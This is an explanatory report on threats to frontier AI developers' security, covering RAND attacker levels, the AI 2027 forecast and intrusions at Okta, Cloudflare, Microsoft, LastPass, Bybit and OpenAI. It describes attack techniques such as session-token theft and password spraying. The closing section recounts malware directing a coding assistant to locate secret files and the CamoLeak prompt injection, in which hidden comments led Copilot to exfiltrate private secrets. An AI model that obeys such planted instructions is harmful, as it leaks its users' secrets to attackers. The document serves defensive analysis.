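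Each score also represents the attacker in the category who is best at that technique. At OC3, that may be a criminal gang for one technique and an employee for another, and no real attacker has the strengths of both. Taken together, the OC3 scores therefore overstate what any one attacker can do.

The focus on a single operation also matters because, as RAND pointed out, a low chance of success adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. Attempts against one company are not fully independent, since a defender who notices the first can block similar ones, but a company with thousands of staff accounts gives an attacker many places to try.

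The ratings deserve the most confidence where experts have seen many attacks. In 2024, experts largely agreed about conventional digital attacks, which include most attacks on corporate logins and devices. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed widely about espionage techniques such as reading data from a machine's electronic emissions. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The ratings for states therefore depend partly on testimony that outsiders cannot check, and RAND warned that these ratings may be too low.

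Even so, RAND rated only eight of the 38 routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Intelligence services have capabilities that other attackers lack, but they can also use common methods such as phishing. A developer that neglects ordinary office security because it is preparing for intelligence services would leave them an easy way in.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

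*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain represents the leading American developer. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) keeps RAND's five levels of attacker but adds time limits and data amounts. To count as secure against a given level, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping attackers at that level from stealing its weights in under two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of stopping them from taking more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's findings.

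One kilobyte is a few paragraphs of text. Dean compared it with the two terabytes that a thief might have to move in a month to steal weights, and described the difference as about a millionfold. His figures differ by a factor of about two billion, which strengthens the case that secrets are harder to protect than weights.

Dean describes attackers using many of the routes that worried RAND's experts. He thought a fairly amateur attempt could obtain important insights through a targeted phishing message or a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. He also named the chat service Slack as a way to get them without an insider's help. He estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company then had relatively broad access to such insights.

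He therefore expected the protection of secrets to lag behind that of weights. In his forecast, OpenBrain can reliably stop OC3 attackers from stealing its weights by December 2026, but it can protect its secrets only against attackers up to OC2. A crime syndicate with a million dollars would have a realistic chance of stealing that month's best ideas.

Dean based some of his estimates on polls of people at AI security workshops. In one, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030. Another had only about ten respondents. People who attend such workshops probably worry more about theft than most security professionals do, and samples this small are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

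The scenario's record so far is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's creators at the AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judges that AI was very good at helping people hack, but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. It does not grade the security levels.

*ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent tally, rated 27 of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario as confirmed, ahead or on track. It found that most predictions about AI's capabilities were running late, but hacking was an important exception. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously found thousands of zero-days, which the scenario had not expected until early 2027. The tally is one person's work and relies on AI agents to collect evidence, although that person approves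 every change of status. Even so, it gives a clearer picture of what AI can do without human help than was available at the start of the year. Finding a flaw is only part of an intrusion, so the result doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole theft.

Dean's central claims remain largely untested. Grading his security levels would require the results of realistic attacks on the leading developers, which companies rarely publish. In the scenario, China steals American weights in early 2027. His expectation that AI would become a formidable hacker within a couple of years has held up best, but it creates a problem for the scale he borrowed.

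### When AI agents do the work

RAND's scale rates attackers by their people, time and money because skilled labour used to be the main limit on what an attacker could do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few key decisions.

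The campaign also showed the limits of AI agents at the time. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Anthropic reported these details and could see the activity because the attackers were using its service. When a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer has no record of the activity.

The scale still applies to a campaign like this, because RAND defines each level as an operation roughly comparable to what a certain number of people could achieve with a certain budget. Two people whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced professionals could therefore carry out an OC3 operation. RAND also stated that each level's title is only an example of who might belong there, and that the definition takes precedence.

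The level of an attack is no longer tied to the kind of attacker behind it. A developer might once have assumed that a hobbyist would have OC1 skills and that only an organised gang could manage OC3. If a hobbyist can rent capabilities equivalent to a gang's, a developer who bases its threat model on who might hold a grudge or want the secrets will underestimate what those people can do.

Dean forecast how large a team of top hackers an AI could replace at lower cost or in less time, if it had to complete 95% of the team's tasks. He predicted that the leading company's best model in December 2026 could replace three people on tasks that take a working day, but less than one on tasks that take 200 hours. If those numbers are about right, AI adds more to quick break-ins than to long operations. They are projections from hacking competitions, and nobody has yet measured how many hackers an AI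 can replace in real attacks on companies.

The time limits in threat models are also less informative than they were. RAND allows an OC2 attacker several weeks, but the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours.

AI agents do less to blur the upper levels of the scale, because they cannot supply much of what defines those levels. They cannot give a private group legal cover, taps on a country's communications or access that a state has built up over decades, and they cannot walk into an office. They blur the scale most between OC1 and OC3, where the differences are mainly in skill, staff and money. Attackers at these levels are also the most likely to depend on the ordinary weaknesses of corporate IT.

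Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI has so far increased the amount of hacking more than it has changed the methods. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

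On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026). Both warnings concern organisations in general, so they are not evidence of a campaign against AI developers. The British assessment also covers only attacks the agency knew about, and the agency is least likely to know about quiet operations by capable states.

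If the agency is right, RAND's catalogue of routes is still a good guide, but the easy routes deserve more weight. An attacker who can make ten times as many attempts for the same money gains most where each attempt is cheap and success depends on somebody's mistake. Software can search continuously for exposed keys and misconfigured services, and write a different phishing message to every employee. Defenders can run the same searches on their own systems, and they know where those systems are, but they have to fix what they find before an attacker uses it.

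The ratings may become outdated fastest for zero-days. There used to be good reason to expect weaker attackers to stick to known flaws, because finding a zero-day took rare skill and buying one could cost more than an OC2 operation's entire budget. A model that finds thousands of zero-days undermines that assumption. The most capable such models have safeguards or restricted access, and the British agency's findings suggest that attackers were not yet relying on new kinds of attack. But the panel gave its ratings in May 2025, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not publish them until July 2026. A developer using the catalogue now should reconsider which attackers could obtain a zero-day, and should not assume that a fully updated laptop is safe from everyone below OC3.

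## Login and identity systems

An attacker without a zero-day can still get into a company by logging in as one of its employees. Single sign-on makes a stolen login more useful to the attacker because it can open many systems. Companies still have good reason to use single sign-on, since it gives staff fewer passwords to forget or reuse and lets the security team set login rules and remove former employees' access in one place.

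### Single sign-on step by step

Suppose a researcher opens the company's chat application in a browser that is not logged in. The application redirects the browser to the identity provider instead of asking for a password. The redirect includes the name of the application the researcher wants to open.

The researcher then proves their identity. Many companies require multi-factor authentication (MFA), meaning at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical security key. This step is safe only if nobody else can supply those proofs and the researcher enters them on the real login page.

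When a user logs in successfully, the identity provider issues a short statement that gives the user's name, the intended application and an expiry time. It signs the statement with a secret cryptographic key, and the application can check the signature with the matching public key. The application depends on the provider to protect the secret key and keep accurate user records. Someone who steals the key can forge statements, as intruders did with a Microsoft signing key in 2023.

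The browser returns the signed statement to the chat application, which checks it and lets the researcher in. The application never receives the password or any data from the physical key. It relies entirely on the provider that the company's administrators have registered, so if the wrong provider is registered, the application will let in anyone that provider confirms.

Finally, the application gives the browser a session token, usually stored in a small file called a cookie, and trusts any later request that carries it. The identity provider also gives the browser a separate session token, which lets the researcher open the document store a minute later without logging in again. This second token is more useful to a thief because it can give access to every application the researcher is allowed to use.

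Administrators of the identity provider can reset a colleague's password, register a new phone as the colleague's second login factor, or give an account access to more applications. An intruder with the same rights can log in as almost any employee, and the applications will accept the login because the provider's signature is genuine. This gives the intruder control of nearly everything that relies on the provider. Some systems add their own check, such as approval by a second person, but an intruder who can impersonate one employee may be able to impersonate the approver too.

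### How intruders get past the login

A simple phishing page collects a password. A more capable one immediately passes whatever the victim types, including any one-time code, to the real login page and keeps the session token that comes back. The attacker then has a logged-in session, even though the victim completed multi-factor authentication correctly.

Some companies send an approval request to the employee's phone instead of a code. An attacker who has the password can trigger one request after another until the employee approves one by mistake or to make the requests stop. Many login services now make the employee type a number shown on the login screen, which prevents careless approvals. This is less effective against an attacker who phones the employee, claims to be from the IT department and reads the number out.

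Every company also needs a way to restore access for staff who have lost a phone or security key. An attacker can call the help desk, pose as one of these employees and ask for a reset. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes a criminal group known as UNC3944 targeting help desks in this way. Okta, which supplies identity providers to other businesses, recommended checks such as seeing the caller before resetting a privileged account in *October Customer Support Security Incident* (Bradbury, 2023). However, some attackers increasingly use deepfakes to steal credentials, according to the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), so a face on a video call is weaker evidence of identity than it was.

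A stolen session token bypasses multi-factor authentication because the application checks the user's identity before it issues the token, not afterwards. The thief needs no password and triggers no prompt that the employee could refuse. Changing the password may not help unless the company also cancels existing sessions. Thieves typically get tokens through malware on a laptop, according to Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*. Many session cookies last a long time, and Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes attackers bundling and selling them.

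OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets a user or administrator authorise one application to use data in another, for example to let a scheduling tool read calendars. The tool receives a token, so it doesn't have to pass the employee's login checks each time it connects. If the tool has permission to read every mailbox in the company, an intruder who takes it over can read them all.

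Palo Alto Networks analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities (users, software services and roles) and found that 99% had more permissions than they needed. Some had not used those permissions for 60 days or more. Such a high figure does little to show which accounts are dangerous, but it suggests that an intruder will rarely find an account limited to the access it needs.

Service accounts are difficult to protect with multi-factor authentication because software uses them with no person present to approve the login. Many rely on a stored password or token that works for anyone who has it. Staff create test accounts for short projects, give them broad permissions to avoid delays and then move on, so the accounts may miss later security improvements. The intrusions at Okta and Microsoft began with neglected accounts of these two kinds.

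### The Okta support system, 2023

The intruder at Okta got in through a service account that could view and update customer support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a company laptop's browser, and the service account's username and password had been saved to the employee's Google account. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, thought the intruder had most likely compromised either that Google account or a personal device, but Okta did not establish which.

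From 28 September to 17 October 2023, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some were HAR files, which record a browser's exchanges with a website and are used by support staff to diagnose faults. A HAR file can include the browser's active session token, and the intruder used such tokens to take over sessions at five customers. *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) points out that the support system was separate from the service that handles customers' logins, which was unaffected. The intruder did not need to break into the login service because customers had uploaded working administrator session tokens to the less protected support system.

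One victim was 1Password, which makes a password manager. On 29 September a member of its IT team received an email about a list of administrators, which they had not requested. According to the company's internal *Security Incident report* (2023), the intruder had used the employee's Okta session to alter and activate a connection to a second identity provider, Google. Okta's support staff recognised this from an earlier campaign, in which attackers added a second provider to impersonate a company's users. The intruder returned on 2 October and tried to log in through the Google connection, but 1Password had removed it. *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023) reported that the intruder had not reached any user data.

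An intruder took over an administrator's Okta session at BeyondTrust, a security company, even though the administrator logged in with FIDO2, a standard for phishing-resistant login, and company policy allowed access to the administrators' console only from managed devices. On 2 October the administrator uploaded a HAR file, a recording of browser traffic, at the request of Okta's support staff. Within 30 minutes the intruder was using the session token in the file, according to BeyondTrust (2023). The device rule kept the intruder out of the console but did not cover the programming interface, through which software can give Okta the same commands. The intruder used it to create an account named "svc_network_backup" to resemble an existing service account. BeyondTrust's staff disabled the account before anyone could use it.

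Okta took much longer than its customers to find the problem. 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September and BeyondTrust on 2 October, but Okta disabled the compromised account only on 17 October, 18 days after the first report. Its investigators initially suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. They then searched the records of support cases, but the intruder had opened files through a separate tab that produced a different kind of log entry. They found those entries only after BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious IP address.

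The same gap misled 1Password. Its security staff confirmed that downloading the HAR file from the support case left a record. Okta's logs contained no such record from before the attack, so the staff ruled out a leak at Okta and treated malware on the employee's laptop as the leading theory. The check was sensible, but the intruder had taken a different route to the file.

The stolen files remained dangerous after Okta disabled the service account. A day later, on 18 October, the network company Cloudflare detected an attack that used one of the tokens in them. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote that the intruder still had access to Okta's support system that day. But the intruder may have used a token stolen before the account was disabled. According to Okta's timeline, a delay in its logs had hidden some of the downloads,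 and Okta did not cancel the tokens in those files until 19 October.

Okta also underestimated how many customers the theft affected, at first saying it was less than 1%. In late November Bradbury disclosed that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, many of whom administer their companies' logins. Okta's investigators had missed this because they recreated the intruder's report with a filter on and got a smaller file. The list contained no passwords, but it would help an attacker phish identity administrators.

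### Four credentials that Cloudflare did not change

Cloudflare contained the October attack quickly and set out to replace every credential that the intruder might have taken. It missed four of the thousands (one service token and three service accounts) because staff wrongly believed they were unused. The intruder began trying them on 14 November.

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what happened next in unusual detail. The intruder used two of the credentials, which belonged to connected business software, to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and opened 202 of about 194,000 pages. Those pages covered topics such as password resets and remote access. On 16 November the intruder created what looked like an ordinary employee's account, to keep access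 if Cloudflare disabled the original account.

The intruder later viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server inside Cloudflare. The company could not tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed that they had. Nobody noticed the intruder for nine days, until an automated alert went off on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added a service account to a group of administrators. Staff disabled that account 35 minutes later, and the intruder's last known activity was the next morning.

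Cloudflare believed a state was responsible for the intrusion, but found no evidence that the intruder reached customer data, the company's global network or its AI models. It credited its access controls and hardware keys with limiting the intrusion. The company still replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and made this work its top priority for over a month.

Cloudflare worried more about passwords and flaws in the stolen code than about the code itself, because it publishes much of its software and discusses its techniques openly. A frontier AI developer would have more to lose from the same intrusion, because its wiki and code repositories are likely to contain algorithmic insights.

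### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

OpenAI's research logins rely on Microsoft's Entra ID service. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft's security team detected an intrusion into the company's corporate email that had begun in late November, about six or seven weeks earlier. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the intrusion a week later and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

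The group that breached Microsoft got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. It used a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords across a set of accounts so that no single account shows many failures. According to the technical account that Microsoft (2024) published on 25 January, the group was careful to make only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts. It also routed its traffic through home internet connections, which made the traffic look like that of ordinary users.

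The account belonged to a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users. That separation should have contained the damage, but the group found an old test application that still had extensive permissions in the corporate environment. The group created more OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes.

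Strong passwords and physical security keys would not have protected the Microsoft executives whose email Midnight Blizzard read, because the applications the group used had permission to open mailboxes directly. The group took messages and attachments from a very small percentage of the company's email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

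Microsoft's investigators traced the activity through the email system's logs. A list of suspicious internet addresses had finally exposed the intruder at Okta, but such a list would have been little help at Microsoft because the attacker's addresses changed constantly.

In January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. In March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to gain further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets, such as credentials that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. The group also attempted up to ten times as many password sprays in February as in January.

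Microsoft argued that the attack demonstrated the danger from well-resourced states, and the group's patience and concealment support that. The group got in, though, by guessing a password, which is an old and ordinary technique. Microsoft acknowledged that its current rules would have required multi-factor authentication on a new account of the same kind, but nobody had applied those rules to this account, which predated them.

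### How often intruders log in

Palo Alto Networks reported in 2026 that identity-based techniques accounted for 65% of initial access in the more than 750 major incidents its response team handled in 2025. Identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. These figures are high partly because the category is broad, covering attacks on users as well as on passwords and tokens. The sample also includes only incidents serious enough for the victim to call in outside help, and the company sells products that address the problem.

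Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a much larger and more varied sample, with over 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. It found that attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws (31%). Credential abuse had fallen to 13%, although Security Point Break (2026) notes that this is partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, as a separate route.

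The two reports disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Verizon's figures for phishing (16%), credential abuse (13%) and pretexting (6%) add up to 35%, slightly more than its figure for software flaws, although some phishing delivers malware instead of capturing a login. Attackers also use credentials after the initial break-in. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied.

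How attackers get in depends heavily on which systems a company runs. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way in across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11%. For intrusions into cloud services, SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's figures as 23% for voice phishing, 16% for stolen credentials, 15% for email phishing and only 6% for exploits. The cloud figures are probably the better guide to a frontier developer's corporate IT, because much of its office software runs in the cloud. None of these reports gives separate figures for AI developers.

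### Hardware keys, device-bound sessions and temporary rights

A hardware key that follows the FIDO2 standard creates a separate cryptographic key pair for each website. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the hardware key signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. A fake login page has a different address, so it cannot obtain a signature that the real site will accept, even if the employee doesn't notice anything wrong. The employee must also touch the key, so a remote attacker cannot wear them down with approval requests.

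Cloudflare credits its hardware keys with stopping an intruder who had compromised Okta's systems in January 2022. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cloudflare thwarted a second attack that August, even though three employees fell for a fake Okta login page. After the 2023 theft from Okta, Zaman and colleagues again recommended hardware keys for every user. Such keys help against phishing but would not have prevented that theft, as BeyondTrust's experience shows. FIDO2 did help BeyondTrust's investigators rule out phishing at once and so trace the token to Okta sooner.

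A company can also undo the benefit of security keys by leaving an easier way to log in. If the help desk will replace a lost key after a phone call, an attacker can ask for a replacement without having to break the cryptography. An attacker can also bypass the key if the login page offers a login code by text message to anyone who says they have forgotten their key.

Device-bound sessions protect an account after login. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials creates a key pair on the user's computer, and Chrome on Windows protects it in the computer's security chip. Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that a website can then ask for proof that the user is still on the same device. The site issues short-lived cookies and renews them only when the browser supplies this proof, so a cookie copied to another computer soon stops working. If Okta had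 bound its sessions this way, the tokens in the HAR files would have worked for minutes at most.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) became generally available, and on by default for users of Google's office software on Windows, only in May 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) describes the protection as reducing the risk of session theft, not eliminating it. Other websites must each add their own support. Google planned a Mac version for later, and the 1Password employee whose session the intruder stole was using a Mac. Even with the protection, malware that stays on the laptop can send requests from there, where the session is still valid.

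After the breach, Okta adopted the simpler measure of asking administrators to log in again if their session moved to a different network. This would probably have caught the intruder at BeyondTrust, who connected from an IP address in Malaysia. It offers less protection against a group like Midnight Blizzard, which could look for a home internet connection to use on the same network as its victim.

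Temporary administrator rights limit what an intruder can do with a stolen session. An administrator normally works with an ordinary account, requests extra rights for a particular task and loses them after a set period, much as OpenAI's staff do with sensitive resources. An account taken over at a random moment will therefore usually have no extra rights. This protection is weaker against thefts like those at Okta, where the sessions came from HAR files. People record these files while trying to fix something, which is when an administrator is most likely to have the extra rights. The rights may also not expire in time, since the intruder at BeyondTrust needed less than half an hour.

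Okta's new default limits end administrator sessions after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. The shorter limit helps if the administrator stops working and someone who has stolen the session is slow to use it. A thief who starts quickly can keep the session active until the 12-hour limit.

These measures do little to protect service accounts and connected applications, which cannot touch a security key and often need access at any hour. Microsoft advises reviewing what each application may do, removing permissions it no longer needs and restricting it to particular mailboxes. The work is tedious, and a company can only do it for accounts it knows about. Cloudflare knew about its four but left them alone because it thought they were idle. Deleting them would have been safer. This would have had no effect if they were idle, but because they were still in use, some software would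 have stopped working and somebody would have found the mistake before the intruder did.

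## Staff machines, developer tools and AI assistants

An intruder who controls a laptop can wait for its owner to log in and then use the open session from the approved device. Even strong login controls therefore depend on the machine being secure, and many machines at an AI developer run unfamiliar software every day.

### What a researcher's laptop holds

A researcher's laptop usually contains copies of the code they are working on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name developers' hard drives among the places where research code ends up. The laptop may also hold notebooks, files that combine code with its results and the author's comments. A notebook can be more useful to a thief than the finished program, because it may also show which settings failed. The chat application gives access to months of discussion, either from files on the laptop or through a session that is already open.

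The laptop also holds credentials. The browser keeps session tokens, and the researcher's tools for reaching cloud services and code repositories often keep keys in plain files so that nobody has to type them again. A program generally runs with the rights of the person who started it, so a malicious program that a researcher starts by mistake can usually read any key the researcher can.

Researchers' computers are harder to lock down than an accountant's. An accountant can do most of the job with a browser, a spreadsheet and a few other programs, so the IT department can block everything else, but researchers have to run new programs. To try a published method, they may download its inventor's code and dozens of packages (bundles of ready-made code from public collections). A company could review all this code first, but a researcher who tests several methods a week would spend much of the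 week waiting. Researchers also work from home and at conferences, where the office network's filters may not protect them.

### LastPass, 2022

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022 an intruder took over a software developer's company MacBook and, after the developer had completed multi-factor authentication, entered the systems where LastPass builds its software. The intruder took technical documents and 14 of about 200 code repositories. LastPass never found out how the intruder had got onto the laptop, partly because the intruder had hidden evidence of the break-in and partly because a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time. The fullest account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £1.2 million.

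To read the backups of LastPass's customer database, an attacker needed a cloud access key and the key that encrypted the backups. The stolen code contained the backup key, but only in encrypted form, and the key to decrypt it was in the work vaults of four senior engineers. LastPass replaced the readable credentials in the stolen code and, by 18 August, its cloud access keys. It believed that the backup key was still safely encrypted.

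On 12 August, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation, an intruder got into the home desktop computer of one of those four engineers. The computer ran a version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music, that had a known and serious flaw. The intruder used the flaw to install a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password. That password opened both the engineer's personal and work vaults, because LastPass encouraged staff to link the two. The intruder got past multi-factor authentication with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted.

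The intruder opened the work vault on 19, 20 and 22 August, just after LastPass had finished changing its access keys. The vault contained both of the missing keys. Over the next month the intruder copied the backups, which included the email addresses of 1.6 million British customers and the encrypted vaults of 1.2 million. Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert on 15 October, but it went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at GoTo, the business LastPass was separating from. The LastPass security team heard about it 18 days later.

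LastPass had sensibly kept the keys in different places and given the last one to only four people. But those four could open their work vaults in a browser on any computer, while staff needed a company laptop to reach the internal network. The company therefore protected its network better than the keys to its most sensitive data. The ICO concluded that allowing only company devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, since the first victim was using a company device. The ICO had no proof that the same attacker was behind both intrusions.

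Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a late 2025 intrusion in which the attackers used cloud keys that had probably first leaked in a 2022 incident at a password management provider. Google does not name the provider, but LastPass fits the description.

At a frontier AI developer, only a few people can approve access to model weights or administer the storage that contains them. If any of them uses a work account on a home computer, an attacker has good reason to find out what other software that computer runs.

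### Bybit, February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a single theft. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that several Bybit employees had to sign each transfer, which they did through Safe{Wallet}, a platform run by another company. The attackers reached Bybit's money through the laptop of one Safe{Wallet} developer.

On 4 February the developer downloaded a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator, probably because the attackers had persuaded them to. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports these findings from Safe{Wallet}, which worked with Mandiant on the investigation. The same group has approached other developers on Telegram and asked for help with a faulty project, which a programmer can hardly give without running the code.

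The developer was one of very few people with higher access to the company's cloud systems. The attackers bypassed multi-factor authentication by taking over sessions the developer had already opened, and they timed their activity to match the developer's working day. On 19 February they added malicious code to the Safe{Wallet} website, where it stayed until 21 February. Bybit's staff then signed what looked like a routine transfer.

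The Safe{Wallet} team blamed Lazarus, a North Korean state-sponsored group, in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation. The team also reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the source code of the Safe{Wallet} website or services. Checking that code more carefully would not have prevented the theft, because the attackers changed the live website.

The attackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, but their connections to the cloud left traces. The connections came from a commercial VPN and identified the computer as running Kali Linux, a system designed for security testing, while the developer used a Mac. An alert for that mismatch might have exposed the attackers during the two weeks before they altered the website.

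The theft also shows a limit of requiring several people to approve something. Bybit's signers all relied on one website to show them what they were signing. The approvals that OpenAI and Anthropic require for access to weights could have the same weakness. If the approvers read each request on the same internal page, an intruder who can alter that page may be able to deceive all of them. The approvers can confirm the details another way, such as by phoning the requester, but few people will do that for every routine approval.

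Google Cloud reports that after the Bybit theft, the same attackers, whom Google tracks as UNC4899, stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency by exploiting a connection between a victim's personal and work devices. It recommends turning off AirDrop and Bluetooth file sharing on company machines, among other measures.

### Poisoned packages

Attackers can also reach developers without contacting anyone. Programmers install packages of code with a package manager, which downloads them from a public registry. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package may depend on others, which the package manager also downloads, so a programmer who asks for one package can receive code from many strangers. Some packages contain a script that runs automatically during installation. An attacker who takes over a popular package can put malware in that script, and it will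 run on the machine of everyone who installs the new version.

In August 2025 attackers put malware into Nx, a popular tool for building software. Google Cloud describes how the attack affected one company, which it does not name. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx add-on, which updated itself and ran the malware. The malware collected system details and access tokens, including one for GitHub, and posted them in a public GitHub repository. Attackers used the GitHub token to get into the company's code and, within 72 hours, had full administrative control of its cloud systems. They copied files, shut down production servers and made the company's private repositories public.

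Software supply chain compromises, such as poisoned packages, accounted for only 3% of the cloud intrusions that Google's responders handled in the second half of 2025. The share is probably higher at companies where most of the staff write code. The attacks also became larger in 2026. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a July alert, describes a criminal group that compromised widely used developer and security tools to steal cloud tokens and other keys.

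Two AI developers have confirmed that one of TeamPCP's attacks reached their staff machines. In May 2026 the group exploited weaknesses in how the TanStack open-source project publishes its packages and distributed 84 malicious packages, according to *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026). The malware was a worm, meaning it spread by itself.

The worm infected two employee devices in OpenAI's corporate environment. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers had accessed some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. It said they had taken a limited amount of credential material from these repositories and no other information or code. It found no evidence that the attack had affected customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or that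 anyone had used the stolen credentials.

The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications so that computers and phones can recognise them as genuine. A thief with a working certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that this had happened, but the infection of two laptops still led it to replace the certificates and tell all users of its Mac applications to update them by 12 June.

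This account comes from OpenAI itself, although an outside firm helped to investigate. The company's claim that the attacker took credentials but not code is plausible, because this kind of malware looks for keys and tokens. But a more patient attacker with the same access would probably have copied the code as well.

Mistral, a French AI company, traced its part in the attack to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure (Mistral, 2026). However, the worm led to the publication of poisoned versions of Mistral's own packages, which customers use to connect their software to its models. The npm versions did not work because they referred to a file that did not exist, and all the poisoned versions were removed from the registries within about three hours.

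### AI assistants

Many programmers now work with a coding assistant, an AI model that runs in their code editor or from the command line. The assistant has to read a project to be useful, and many assistants can also run commands, install packages and contact other services, usually with the permissions of the person using them. On a company's staff machines, such an assistant is in effect a second user that works very quickly and that outsiders may be able to influence.

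Google Cloud found that the malware in the Nx attack gave the AI assistant on an employee's machine a written instruction to find configuration files, logs and similar files and list their locations. Software that watches for unfamiliar programs could easily miss such a search, because the assistant was already installed and routinely reads files. Google recommends monitoring AI assistants as closely as the command-line tools that administrators use.

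Each add-on to an AI tool is another package that somebody has to trust, and so another possible way in for attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google's threat analysts connect the rapid adoption of AI coding tools with several large supply chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026. The analysts point to the growing number of open-source components made for AI, such as MCP servers, which connect a model to outside data and tools.

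An assistant can also leak secrets when no attacker has tampered with it, a route that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in their catalogue. Suppose that a company lets one assistant search all its repositories. Unless the assistant checks what each employee may open, someone who works on the company's website could ask how the training code solves a problem and get a detailed answer, even if the repository's settings bar them from opening that code. An intruder on that person's laptop could do the same.

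A company can stop its AI assistant from revealing restricted files to employees by having it search only the files that the person asking can open. This does not work if the company has trained a model on all its internal code, because the model may repeat that code to anyone who uses it. The company would then need to train separate models for separate groups or leave the most sensitive code out of the training data. Employees may not realise that an answer contains restricted information, so companies probably hear about few of these leaks.

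An assistant with correct permissions can still be misused if somebody else can give it instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the assistant will read, and the assistant treats it as a request from its user. In 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security used a flaw he called CamoLeak to demonstrate this against GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code.

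Mayraz hid instructions for Copilot in a comment on a proposed code change, where people reading the proposal on GitHub could not see them. When another user asked Copilot about the proposal, it followed the instructions and searched that user's private repositories for secrets. GitHub's rules against loading content from unknown sites should have kept the secrets from getting out, but Mayraz got around the rules with GitHub's own image service. He prepared a tiny image for each character, and Copilot's answer made the victim's browser load the images in the order that spelled out the stolen text.
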